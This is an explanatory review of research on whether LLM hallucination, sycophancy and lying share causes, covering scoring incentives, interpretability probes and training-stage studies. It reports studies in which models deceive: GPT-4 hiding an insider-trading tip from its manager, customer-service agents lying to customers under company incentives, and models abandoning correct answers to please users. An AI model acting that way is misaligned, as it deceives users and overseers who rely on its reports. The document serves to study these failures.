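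The bound applies to facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala also argue that the bound should be low for references to books and articles, because most publications appear in several places. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, so they must have another cause, perhaps a model's limited capacity to store so many titles.

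A model can also get a fact wrong when it has the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and counted one D.

The mathematics assumes error-free training text, but errors in real text would only raise the model's error rate. Calibration matters more. Kalai and colleagues expect the miscalibration term δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could predict its training text better by raising or lowering all its above-threshold probabilities together. Post-training can change that. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

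A model can't avoid hallucination merely by being badly calibrated, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler quantity, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text. They assume that true statements are rare among possible ones and that nothing in the text indicates which unseen statements are true. Under these assumptions, the new statements a model produces will usually be false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text alone doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

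Abstaining reduces hallucination. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound doesn't apply to it because it is miscalibrated, abstaining far more often than the people who wrote the text. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. In their plain-language account for OpenAI, they add that abstaining may be easier for a small model than a large one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

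Other proofs that hallucination is inevitable concern a different kind of limit. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the fact that for any list of models, one can define a set of right answers on which every model fails somewhere. This guarantees a failure but doesn't show how often users will meet one. Abstention also changes this result. According to *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), a system can avoid hallucination by declining to answer, but in the worst case it may have to decline a great deal.

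### Why models guess when they could abstain

If a model can abstain, missing knowledge explains why it doesn't have the right answer but not why it gives a wrong one. The other half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is about why models answer instead of abstaining.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, however unsure the model is. A model that is 30% sure of a date earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know".

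Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to each question and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A guess made with confidence *p* is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point and the model's guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it should abstain. With a threshold of 25%, a mistake costs a third of a point and the same guess is worth about 0.07, so it should answer. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the question because, without it, test-takers can't know how cautious to be.

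"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6 and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The last column subtracts one point for each mistake.

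| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Ranked by right answers, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it is wrong nearly three times as often.

This half of the argument supports the one-cause view because it attributes the guessing that persists to grading. It also explains why access to information may not be enough to stop the guessing, since a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

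Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate two possible causes of invented citations, ignorance and incentive. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of open models, from base models to later stages of training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions asked for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that don't exist. A model that invents citations only because it can't recall real ones should behave much the same on the obscure and the impossible questions, since it can't answer either. If rewards had taught it to invent, Naboulsi expected post-training to increase invention most where the incentive was strongest.

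Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase wasn't concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted. With twelve versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the target size. Adding three more versions raised the chance to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

Asking for citations made the post-trained models invent far more of them, but didn't have this effect on the base models. The difference between the two groups was 47.8 percentage points. Part of the effect remained when Naboulsi compared the request with one that asked only for a longer answer. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain this, because asking for a citation doesn't remove any knowledge from a model. But the result doesn't prove that rewards taught the models to invent citations. Naboulsi points out that ordinary instruction-following could also produce it,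 because a model that has learned to do as users ask will supply citations on request even when it has none.

### Sycophancy as too much weight on the user

The separate-causes view of sycophancy starts from the fact that an assistant has to let the user's words change its answers. Otherwise it couldn't take a correction or tailor a recipe to an allergy. Users are also often right, so their claims are evidence.

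Suppose a model's own information favours Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital by nine to one, but a user insists on Sydney. If users are four times as likely to insist on a capital when it is right as when it is wrong, the odds should fall to nine to four, and the model should still say Canberra. If the model instead treats users as twenty times as likely to insist when they are right, the odds become nine to twenty, and it says Sydney. The error comes from giving the user's claim too much weight, not from missing knowledge or anything the model stands to gain.

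This account explains sycophancy well when the user states a checkable claim. It fits less well with praise for a dull poem, where there is no claim to weigh. The model must instead be giving weight to what the user would like to hear, which is closer to seeking approval. Even for checkable claims, something must have set the weight on the user's claim too high, and an obvious candidate is preference data that reward agreement. So the account explains how a model comes to give a sycophantic answer, but something like the approval view is needed to explain why the model is built that way.

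### Lying as a means to something

On the separate-causes view, a statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes and also serves a purpose. The second condition is needed because a model can contradict what it knows without any purpose.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and keep quiet. The machine would have produced the same words if nobody could be deceived and there were nothing to gain, even though they look like a plan to deceive.

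The best-known early example of a model appearing to lie for gain comes from *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2023. They had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm under pressure to perform. It received an insider tip, traded on it and reported the trade to its manager without disclosing the tip. Nobody had told it to lie. The tip was in its prompt, so it had the information it withheld, and no user was pressing it to agree. The concealment seemed to serve its assigned role, as the separate-causes view predicts.

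Shkolnikov accepts that GPT-4 behaved deceptively but questions whether the gain explains it. The experimenters had supplied the role and the pressure, and the model might have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Shkolnikov therefore rebuilt the scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After the trade, Shkolnikov asked each model whether it had received non-public information before the announcement, and measured how strongly it favoured the false "no" before answering.

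One comparison varied whether the manager, Amy, already knew about the tip. When she didn't, the preference for concealing it was higher by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. So in both models, this preference depended on whether a false answer could mislead anyone. The size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question. With negative phrasing, it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

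Shkolnikov also tested the effect of the goal itself by telling the models to maximise quarterly returns and making concealment either protect the profits or forfeit them. A model pursuing the goal should conceal more in the first case and less in the second. With positive phrasing, the instruction increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected profits, but also by 3 points when it forfeited them. The figures for Qwen were 9 and 4. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because the models didn't reliably keep track of what concealment would cost in these conditions. Spelling out how to conceal had a much larger effect, raising concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen compared with giving only a goal and a reason to hide the tip. At least in these models, the false answer depended more on instructions than on any calculation of profit.

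Newer benchmarks separate lying from ignorance more carefully. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models as customer service agents in areas such as refunds, insurance claims and vehicle recalls. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and only cases it gets right count towards its lying rate. It then receives private instructions that favour the company but don't mention lying, and talks to a simulated customer. Lying rates ranged from zero to 54% across models. Direct orders to deny the claim usually raised them sharply, for example from 9% to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a wary customer. *DecepEval* (2026) pairs neutral and tempting versions of 1,532 tasks, and finds that pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict make nine frontier models more deceptive.

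These results fit the idea that lying requires an incentive. The models could give the correct answer, but many lied when given a reason to hide it. Others stayed almost completely honest under the same incentive, so the incentive can't be the whole cause.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared what happens inside a model when it lies and when it hallucinates. They asked a small Llama model questions such as what the capital of Australia is, sometimes adding an instruction to lie. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had been told to lie, and as a hallucination otherwise. When the model lied, they could read candidate answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" from its intermediate layers while it was still processing the formatting that precedes its answer.

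They then searched for the attention heads that mattered most for lying. An attention head is a small component that moves information between positions in the text, and this model has 1,024 of them. On questions where the model rarely hallucinated but almost always lied when told to, switching off 12 heads lowered its rate of wrong answers to the hallucination rate. In the model's internal activity, hallucinations were also closer to true answers than lies were.

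This is what one would expect if lying used its own machinery, but these lies were requested, so the person asking wasn't deceived. The 12 heads might carry out an instruction to answer wrongly but play no part when a model misleads someone for its own ends. However, Huan and colleagues found that disabling heads also reduced lying in longer conversations.

They also tested a more ordinary case, in which a model playing a salesperson had three rounds of conversation to sell a product with known faults and was scored on honesty and sales. Changing the personality described in the prompt changed the balance between the two scores. Steering the model towards honesty, by adding a pattern to its internal activity, generally reduced its sales, so lying did help it sell. But the steered model still sold more than one that reached the same level of honesty through its prompt alone, which suggests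 that some of the lies were unnecessary.

### Immediate and remote causes

Even if the three behaviours have separate immediate causes, those causes could share an earlier one, just as a single bonus can lead a shop assistant to guess, flatter and conceal. Separating the situation a model is in from how it responds helps show where a shared cause could act.

| Behaviour | Situation | What the model does | What it could do instead |
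|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | It lacks the fact | Guesses | Say that it doesn't know |
| Sycophancy | The user favours a wrong answer | Agrees | Correct the user |
| Lying | A falsehood would help | States it | Accept the loss |

The three behaviours clearly occur in different situations, and training for approval doesn't create those situations. A stranger's birthday, for example, is missing from the training text whatever graders prefer. But training can influence how the model responds in each situation, and the same pressure could push it towards the worse option every time. The separate-causes view is then right about when each behaviour occurs, but training for approval may still explain why the model doesn't choose the better option.

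Finding separate immediate causes also does not settle the matter, because they can be found even within a single behaviour. Hallucination can involve missing facts or miscounted letters, and sycophancy includes deference and capitulation, which vary almost independently across models on moral questions. By the same reasoning, these four and lying would each have their own cause, and closer study would add more. Yet few people would conclude that the different kinds of hallucination have nothing in common.

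It is harder to say how far back a common origin goes. Grading can explain only the guessing that persists after pretraining. Shkolnikov couldn't determine whether the models' tactics for lying came from the prompt, from later training or from the many accounts of concealment in ordinary text. In the customer service study, fine-tuning small models towards honest replies made them lie less, but rewarding outcomes that favoured the company didn't make them lie significantly more. The experiments were small, but they suggest that a general reward for approval may not reliably teach lying either.

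To rule out a common origin, defenders of separate causes would have to show that the models' choices, and not just the situations, come from different parts of training. Naboulsi describes a kind of experiment that could show this for invented citations, in which researchers change the reward during training and measure whether the model invents more or fewer of them.

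## The view that knowledge divides them into two groups

An intermediate view, between one shared cause and three separate ones, treats hallucination as falsehood stated in ignorance, and lying and much sycophancy as falsehoods that contradict something the model has learned. A model that never learned Australia's capital and answers "Sydney" belongs in the first group. A model that has learned the capital and still answers "Sydney" belongs in the second, whether it does so to please a user or to win a quiz.

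The two groups would need different fixes. More information, or credit for abstaining, should help a model that doesn't know the answer but do little for one that already has it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) also gives the view some support, reporting that sycophancy and lying share attention heads.

This view sorts wrong answers by whether the model had the right one when it answered. Researchers check this by asking the question again without pressure, measuring the model's confidence, or decoding the answer from its internal activations.

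### How to check what a model knows

The simplest check is to ask the question again, but researchers differ on what counts as passing. Kim and colleagues treat a fact as known if any of their reworded questions gets the right answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, use a stricter test. They sampled six answers to each question in a neutral prompt. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as ignorant if all six were wrong, and they set aside questions with mixed results.

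The difference matters most when there are few possible answers. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, but only one chance in 4,096 of being right six times out of six.

Asking again can also change more than the pressure on the model. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) had four models judge bets on factual questions. Some bets were between the user and a friend, and others were between two friends, which left no user to flatter. All four models leaned towards whichever answer came last, even when the bet was between two friends. The user's opinion also influenced them more when it came last. So a model that switches to "Sydney" after a user suggests it may be reacting partly to where the word appears. More seriously, deleting the user's claim removes any evidence it carried as well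 as the pressure. The test shows what the model would have said without the claim, which may differ from what it believed after reading it.

Confidence is quicker to measure. Researchers can measure the probability a model gives to the first word of its answer, the gap between that probability and the next most likely word's, or how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. A model guessing a stranger's birthday should spread its probability over many dates. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), most hallucination studies score only correctness, so they treat a confident error the same as a hedged one.

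However, the probability that a model will give an answer is not the probability that the answer is true. A model told to lie about the capital of Australia may be 95% likely to say "Sydney" while having no doubt that the capital is Canberra. High confidence is therefore only weak evidence that a model believes its answer, although low confidence is decent evidence that it doesn't know.

Only decoding lets researchers examine the error as it happens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the answer. With a method called the logit lens, researchers apply the model's output step to an earlier layer to see which answer it favours at that point. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer will be right. But a model may carry information it doesn't use, so if researchers find "Canberra"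 in the activations, they also have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Failing to find "Canberra" doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form the method can't read.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The best evidence that some hallucination comes from ignorance is from studies of how models react to unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, and found some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of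 the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a supposed Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

These features also affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, it declined almost every question about unfamiliar names and even refused one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature works partly by weakening later attention heads that fetch facts about the name. The effects were similar but smaller in a larger Gemma and in a Llama model.

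In 2025 Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote declining are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names, called known-answer features, suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it apologises and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

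The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. When Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the default of declining, even though Claude had no reliable answer. When the researchers turned the familiarity features down far enough, Claude declined. This account is incomplete, though. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the unknown-name features didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

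In the Karpathy case, the model lacks the fact and doesn't register the gap. But a model can lack a fact and still carry some sign of doubt. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active before the answer begins, that also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown matters. It could tell a wrong answer from a right one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%, yet the model still gave both answers. When a model guesses like this, it presents as fact something that its own activations imperfectly mark as doubtful. That is more than pure ignorance, but it isn't a lie, because the model has no belief about the fact to contradict.

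### Wrong answers from models that know better

The two-group view is harder to reconcile with cases in which a model knows a fact, faces no pressure and still gets it wrong. Simhi and colleagues established what three small models knew, then asked the same questions in altered prompts. The mildest prompt told the model to be factual and precise and gave one example. With that prompt, the models gave wrong answers to 4–12% of the questions they knew. Llama had consistently said that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but now it said the Arctic fox. When the prompt included three wrong answers to other questions, the error rate was 11–24%.

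Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of errors when the models knew the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% when they didn't. This is good evidence that the distinction matters, because it predicts which errors a prompt can repair. But both kinds of error look like ordinary hallucinations to a user, and neither involves flattery or deceit.

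Some of these errors are also confident. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used prompts such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project. They set the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10–40% of the errors made despite knowing the answer lay above it. Chance doesn't explain these confident errors well, because the same ones recurred in different prompts. For Llama on trivia questions, the confident errors from two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Turning a base model into an assistant also made its confidence less informative. In one test, about a fifth of a Mistral base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the assistant version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

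These were small models from 2024, but newer ones make similar mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with descriptions that fit two similar scientists until a final fact rules one out. Separate questions check whether the model knows the relevant facts about each scientist. Across eight configurations, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases when given only the two names to choose from. In many of these cases, the model had answered the separate questions correctly. Another test uses everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Models often say to walk, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. On 500 such questions, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

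The paper's explanation is that a common association crowds out the relevant fact. In its model, the odds of the tempting answer against the right one are at least roughly

(π<sub>s</sub> / π<sub>r</sub>) · (*c*<sub>s</sub> / *c*<sub>r</sub>),

where π<sub>s</sub> and π<sub>r</sub> measure how common the tempting and the right associations are in the training text, and *c*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>r</sub> how strongly each leads to its answer. If text pairs short distances with walking fifty times as often as it pairs car washes with driving, and both associations are equally strong, the odds are fifty to one in favour of walking. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two, which is close to assuming the failure it explains. The paper limits this assumption to pairs that rarely appear together in training. The errors themselves are stronger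 evidence than the formula.

The knowledge test would put these slips in the second group, with lies. But they please nobody and serve no goal, so a wish to mislead or to be liked can't be the single cause of everything in that group.

### Whether yielding is a change of belief

On this view, a sycophantic model still knows the right answer when it agrees with a wrong one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the right answer layer by layer. They gave seven models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. The models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. This rate includes questions a model might have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often models abandoned an answer they knew.

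In the first ten layers of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the model didn't clearly favor either answer. Between layers 16 and 19, it began to favor the right answer if the user had expressed no opinion, and the user's answer if they had. Its wider predictions diverged between the two conditions a few layers later. Wang and colleagues then copied activations between runs with and without a user opinion. Copying from the neutral run reduced agreement with the user's answer by 36%, and copying the other way made the model choose that answer even though no user had suggested it. This shows that the late activations control the answer. But they were copied at the last layer, where the answer is almost complete, so the experiment reveals little about how the change begins.

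Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge. But in their measurements, when the prompt contained the user's opinion, Llama never strongly favored the right answer at any layer. Llama had the knowledge, since it appeared when the prompt contained no opinion, but it doesn't seem to have worked out the right answer and then replaced it. The logit lens could have missed a trace of the right answer, but what it detected looks more like persuasion than concealment.

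Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this idea directly. In-context updating means revising an answer because of information in the conversation. They took questions that four frontier models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) answered correctly. They then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question, and varied who made the claim.

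The models followed false claims from other sources as well as from users. A professor or a textbook influenced them far more than the user's opinion did, and a source with a stated accuracy of 90% influenced them more than one with 20%. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer. However, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or stranger.

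They also varied who would see the answer. In one version the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only a private grader would see it. If a model still had the right answer and was agreeing only to please the user, it should give the right answer in private. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both versions. The models understood the difference, since they could use it to choose the better option in a separate points game.

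This is the strongest evidence against the view that models don't believe their sycophantic answers to factual questions. However, both versions told the model that its score depended only on being correct, so it had little reason to humour the user in either. Training might also have given the model a habit of pleasing users that operates whether or not they are watching. The result is therefore better evidence of what the model believes when it answers than of how it came to give users so much weight.

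To see whether the two behaviours share components, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. They chose these weights without using any examples of claims from outside sources. The table shows, in log-odds, how far claims moved the models before and after this change. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 270, and a shift of 3.63 by about 38.

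| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A user suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| A reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| A reliable source corrects a mistake | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

The change made the models less sycophantic, but also less likely to accept good corrections. In Llama, acceptance of good corrections fell more than sycophancy did. Scores on most general tests barely changed, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights for Llama and 30% for Qwen matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples matched 85% and 70%, while selecting for factual recall matched about 1%. Sycophancy and accepting good corrections therefore share some of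 the selected weights, but well under half.

The frontier models showed a similar trade-off in their behaviour. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic partly because it seldom changes its answer, whoever makes the suggestion.

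### A user who claims to be an expert

Suppose a model correctly says that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean. The user replies that they are a marine geologist and that it is in the Pacific, and the model agrees. It may have trusted the user's expertise, or it may be agreeing while still holding its original answer. Asking again in a new conversation can't show which, because the model would say "Indian Ocean" in either case. A test has to keep the user's claim in the conversation and change something else.

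| What changes | If the model has changed its belief | If it is humouring the user |
|---|---|---|
| The geologist is someone else, and the user has no opinion | It still tends to say Pacific | It says Pacific less often |
| Only a private grader sees the answer | Pacific | Indian Ocean |
| It must label a map for a reader who isn't the user | It puts the trench in the Pacific | It puts the trench in the Indian Ocean |

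The map would be the most telling test because the model has to use the answer, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model believes an announcement about who is watching. If the model tells the user "Pacific" but labels the trench correctly on the map for everyone else, its reply to the user is both sycophantic and a lie. If it also puts the trench in the Pacific on the map, the user has persuaded it. If its labels vary from one attempt to the next, it may have no settled belief.

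Existing results are mixed. In the small models that Wang and colleagues tested, claiming to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, and Llama's activations for intermediate and advanced users were almost identical. A model that weighed evidence sensibly would trust a professor more than a novice. Changing "I believe" to "they believe", with the same credentials, also lowered agreement, which suggests that the models agree partly because the opinion is the user's own. The frontier models in the 2026 study did respond to credentials, but these were the credentials of outside sources, not of the user. If those models treat a user's credentials in the same way, agreeing with the geologist would be mostly misplaced trust.

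### How clean the division is

The two-group view combines two questions that can have different answers: whether the model can produce the right answer at all, and whether it still holds that answer in the current conversation.

| Why the model gives a wrong answer | Right in a new conversation? | Still holds the right answer in this one? |
|---|---|---|
| It never learned the fact | No | No |
| It slips after a harmless change of wording | Yes | Apparently not |
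| The user persuades it | Yes | No |
| It humours the user | Yes | Yes |
| It lies to achieve something | Yes | Yes |

The first question separates errors of ignorance from all others, and the results on which errors a prompt can fix suggest that this distinction is real. But it groups lies with unintended slips. The second question groups lying with humouring the user, as the view requires, but it puts cases where the user has persuaded the model in the other group. On current evidence, much of the factual sycophancy in frontier models looks like persuasion.

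Lying seems to depend more on the audience than sycophancy does. In Shkolnikov's insider-trading experiments, both models were more inclined to hide the tip from a manager who didn't already know about it. Whether the user would see the answer made little difference to sycophancy, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

Neither question applies to praise for a dull poem. Removing the 1,000 weights didn't consistently reduce this kind of sycophancy, and in both models it made feedback on mathematics more positive. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* finds that Llama represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions more separately than Gemma does, so even the distinction between those two may depend on the model.

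The second question matters more to developers. Training a model to say what it believes could stop it from lying or humouring users, but wouldn't help once a user has persuaded it of something false. That model would need to get better at judging whom to trust.

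## When in training each behaviour appears

Knowing when sycophancy, hallucination or lying first appears in training helps narrow down its cause. Training a model to win approval can't have created a behaviour the model already had, though it may still determine how often the behaviour occurs.

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Researchers can use these to test when a behaviour appears by putting the same questions to the base model, the version fine-tuned on example answers, the version after preference optimization, and the released assistant.

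The stage at which a behaviour appears does not prove whether training on human approval caused it. A behaviour that first appears in post-training may come from fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the model to imitate them without anyone scoring what it writes. A base model can also pick up habits that come from approval, because its training text may include conversations written by assistants that other developers had trained on people's preferences.

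### An old disagreement about sycophancy

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute over when sycophancy appears to 2022, when Perez and colleagues reported that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and more of it after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers). The tuned version, Flan-PaLM, would endorse a false sum if the user did, but rejected the same sum when the user gave no opinion.

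In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, compared with about 50% expected from a model that ignored the user. The only models that clearly tended to agree with users were some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned ones.

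All these models are now obsolete, but newer ones produced the same split. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and post-trained models from five families on multiple-choice questions with added misleading cues, such as a user's guess or a faked earlier answer from the assistant. In four families, the base model switched from the right answer to the suggested one less than 4% as often as its post-trained version. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after post-training.

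The fifth base model, Qwen2.5 7B, switched more often than its post-trained version (5,580 times compared with about 3,680). Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. The base model may therefore have indirectly picked up the effects of training for approval, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

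### Push and gap

Yao and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the suggestion pulls the model and also on how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. They measure firmness as a gap,

gap = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each option. They take this measurement once with the bare question and once with the suggestion added. The push is the amount of the lead that the suggestion removes:

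push = gap before − gap after.

If the model switches to the suggested answer, the gap afterwards is zero or negative, so the push was at least as large as the original gap. A push that large doesn't guarantee that switch, because a third option occasionally overtakes both.

Suppose two models must choose between Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital. A user who favours Sydney lowers each model's log-odds of choosing Canberra by 2, which divides the odds by about 7.4.

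| | Probability of Canberra before | Gap before | Gap after | Probability of Canberra after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less firm model | 75% | 1.10 | −0.90 | 29% | Sydney |
| Firmer model | 98% | 3.89 | 1.89 | 87% | Canberra |

The user influenced both models equally, but counting changed answers would make the first look sycophantic and the second resistant. The firmer model would also be harder to correct if it were wrong.

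### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and the versions trained from it. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral series. Each model answered questions from four multiple-choice datasets, with and without a sentence giving someone's claim that one of the options was correct. The sentences varied in who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke.

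Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its runner-up two to twenty times as large, while accuracy mostly moved by a few percentage points. Suggestions such as "I think the answer is B" pushed post-trained models no less than their base models, but changed their answers less often because the leads were larger. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separated the lead from the push in a similar way for 56 open models, and also found that instruction tuning works mainly by enlarging the lead of the true answer.

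Every base model shifted towards the answer option that a sentence named, and some sources already had more influence than others. For example, a professor shifted the models' answers more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons between sources and checked whether each base model and its released descendant agreed on each dataset. The same source had the larger effect in both models in 196 of 200 cases. So post-training doesn't create the ranking of sources, although it can widen the differences between them.

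But much of this early deference may just be models favouring whichever option was mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't say which answer is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the base models, an endorsement from a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds beyond that bare mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. By release, this had grown to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, a factor of roughly 7 to 55, but had barely changed in the Llama models. Some deference therefore comes from pretraining, while in several model families most of the extra weight given to a credible source or the user comes later.

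These results don't fully explain the low counts that Gupta and colleagues found. They counted a switch only if the model answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that performs poorly on prompts designed for assistants would show few switches even if it were easily swayed. But when Yao and colleagues put base models into a chat format, the models still deferred. The two studies also used different cues, and nobody has run both sets on the same models.

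### Giving in to an objection

Capitulation developed differently. After a model had answered correctly, Yao and colleagues had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and names no alternative. They could measure only three of the four base models this way, because the fourth stopped answering with a letter. With few exceptions, those three abandoned at most 20% of their right answers at any level of firmness, and almost none of those they held most firmly. The released assistants abandoned more than half of the right answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

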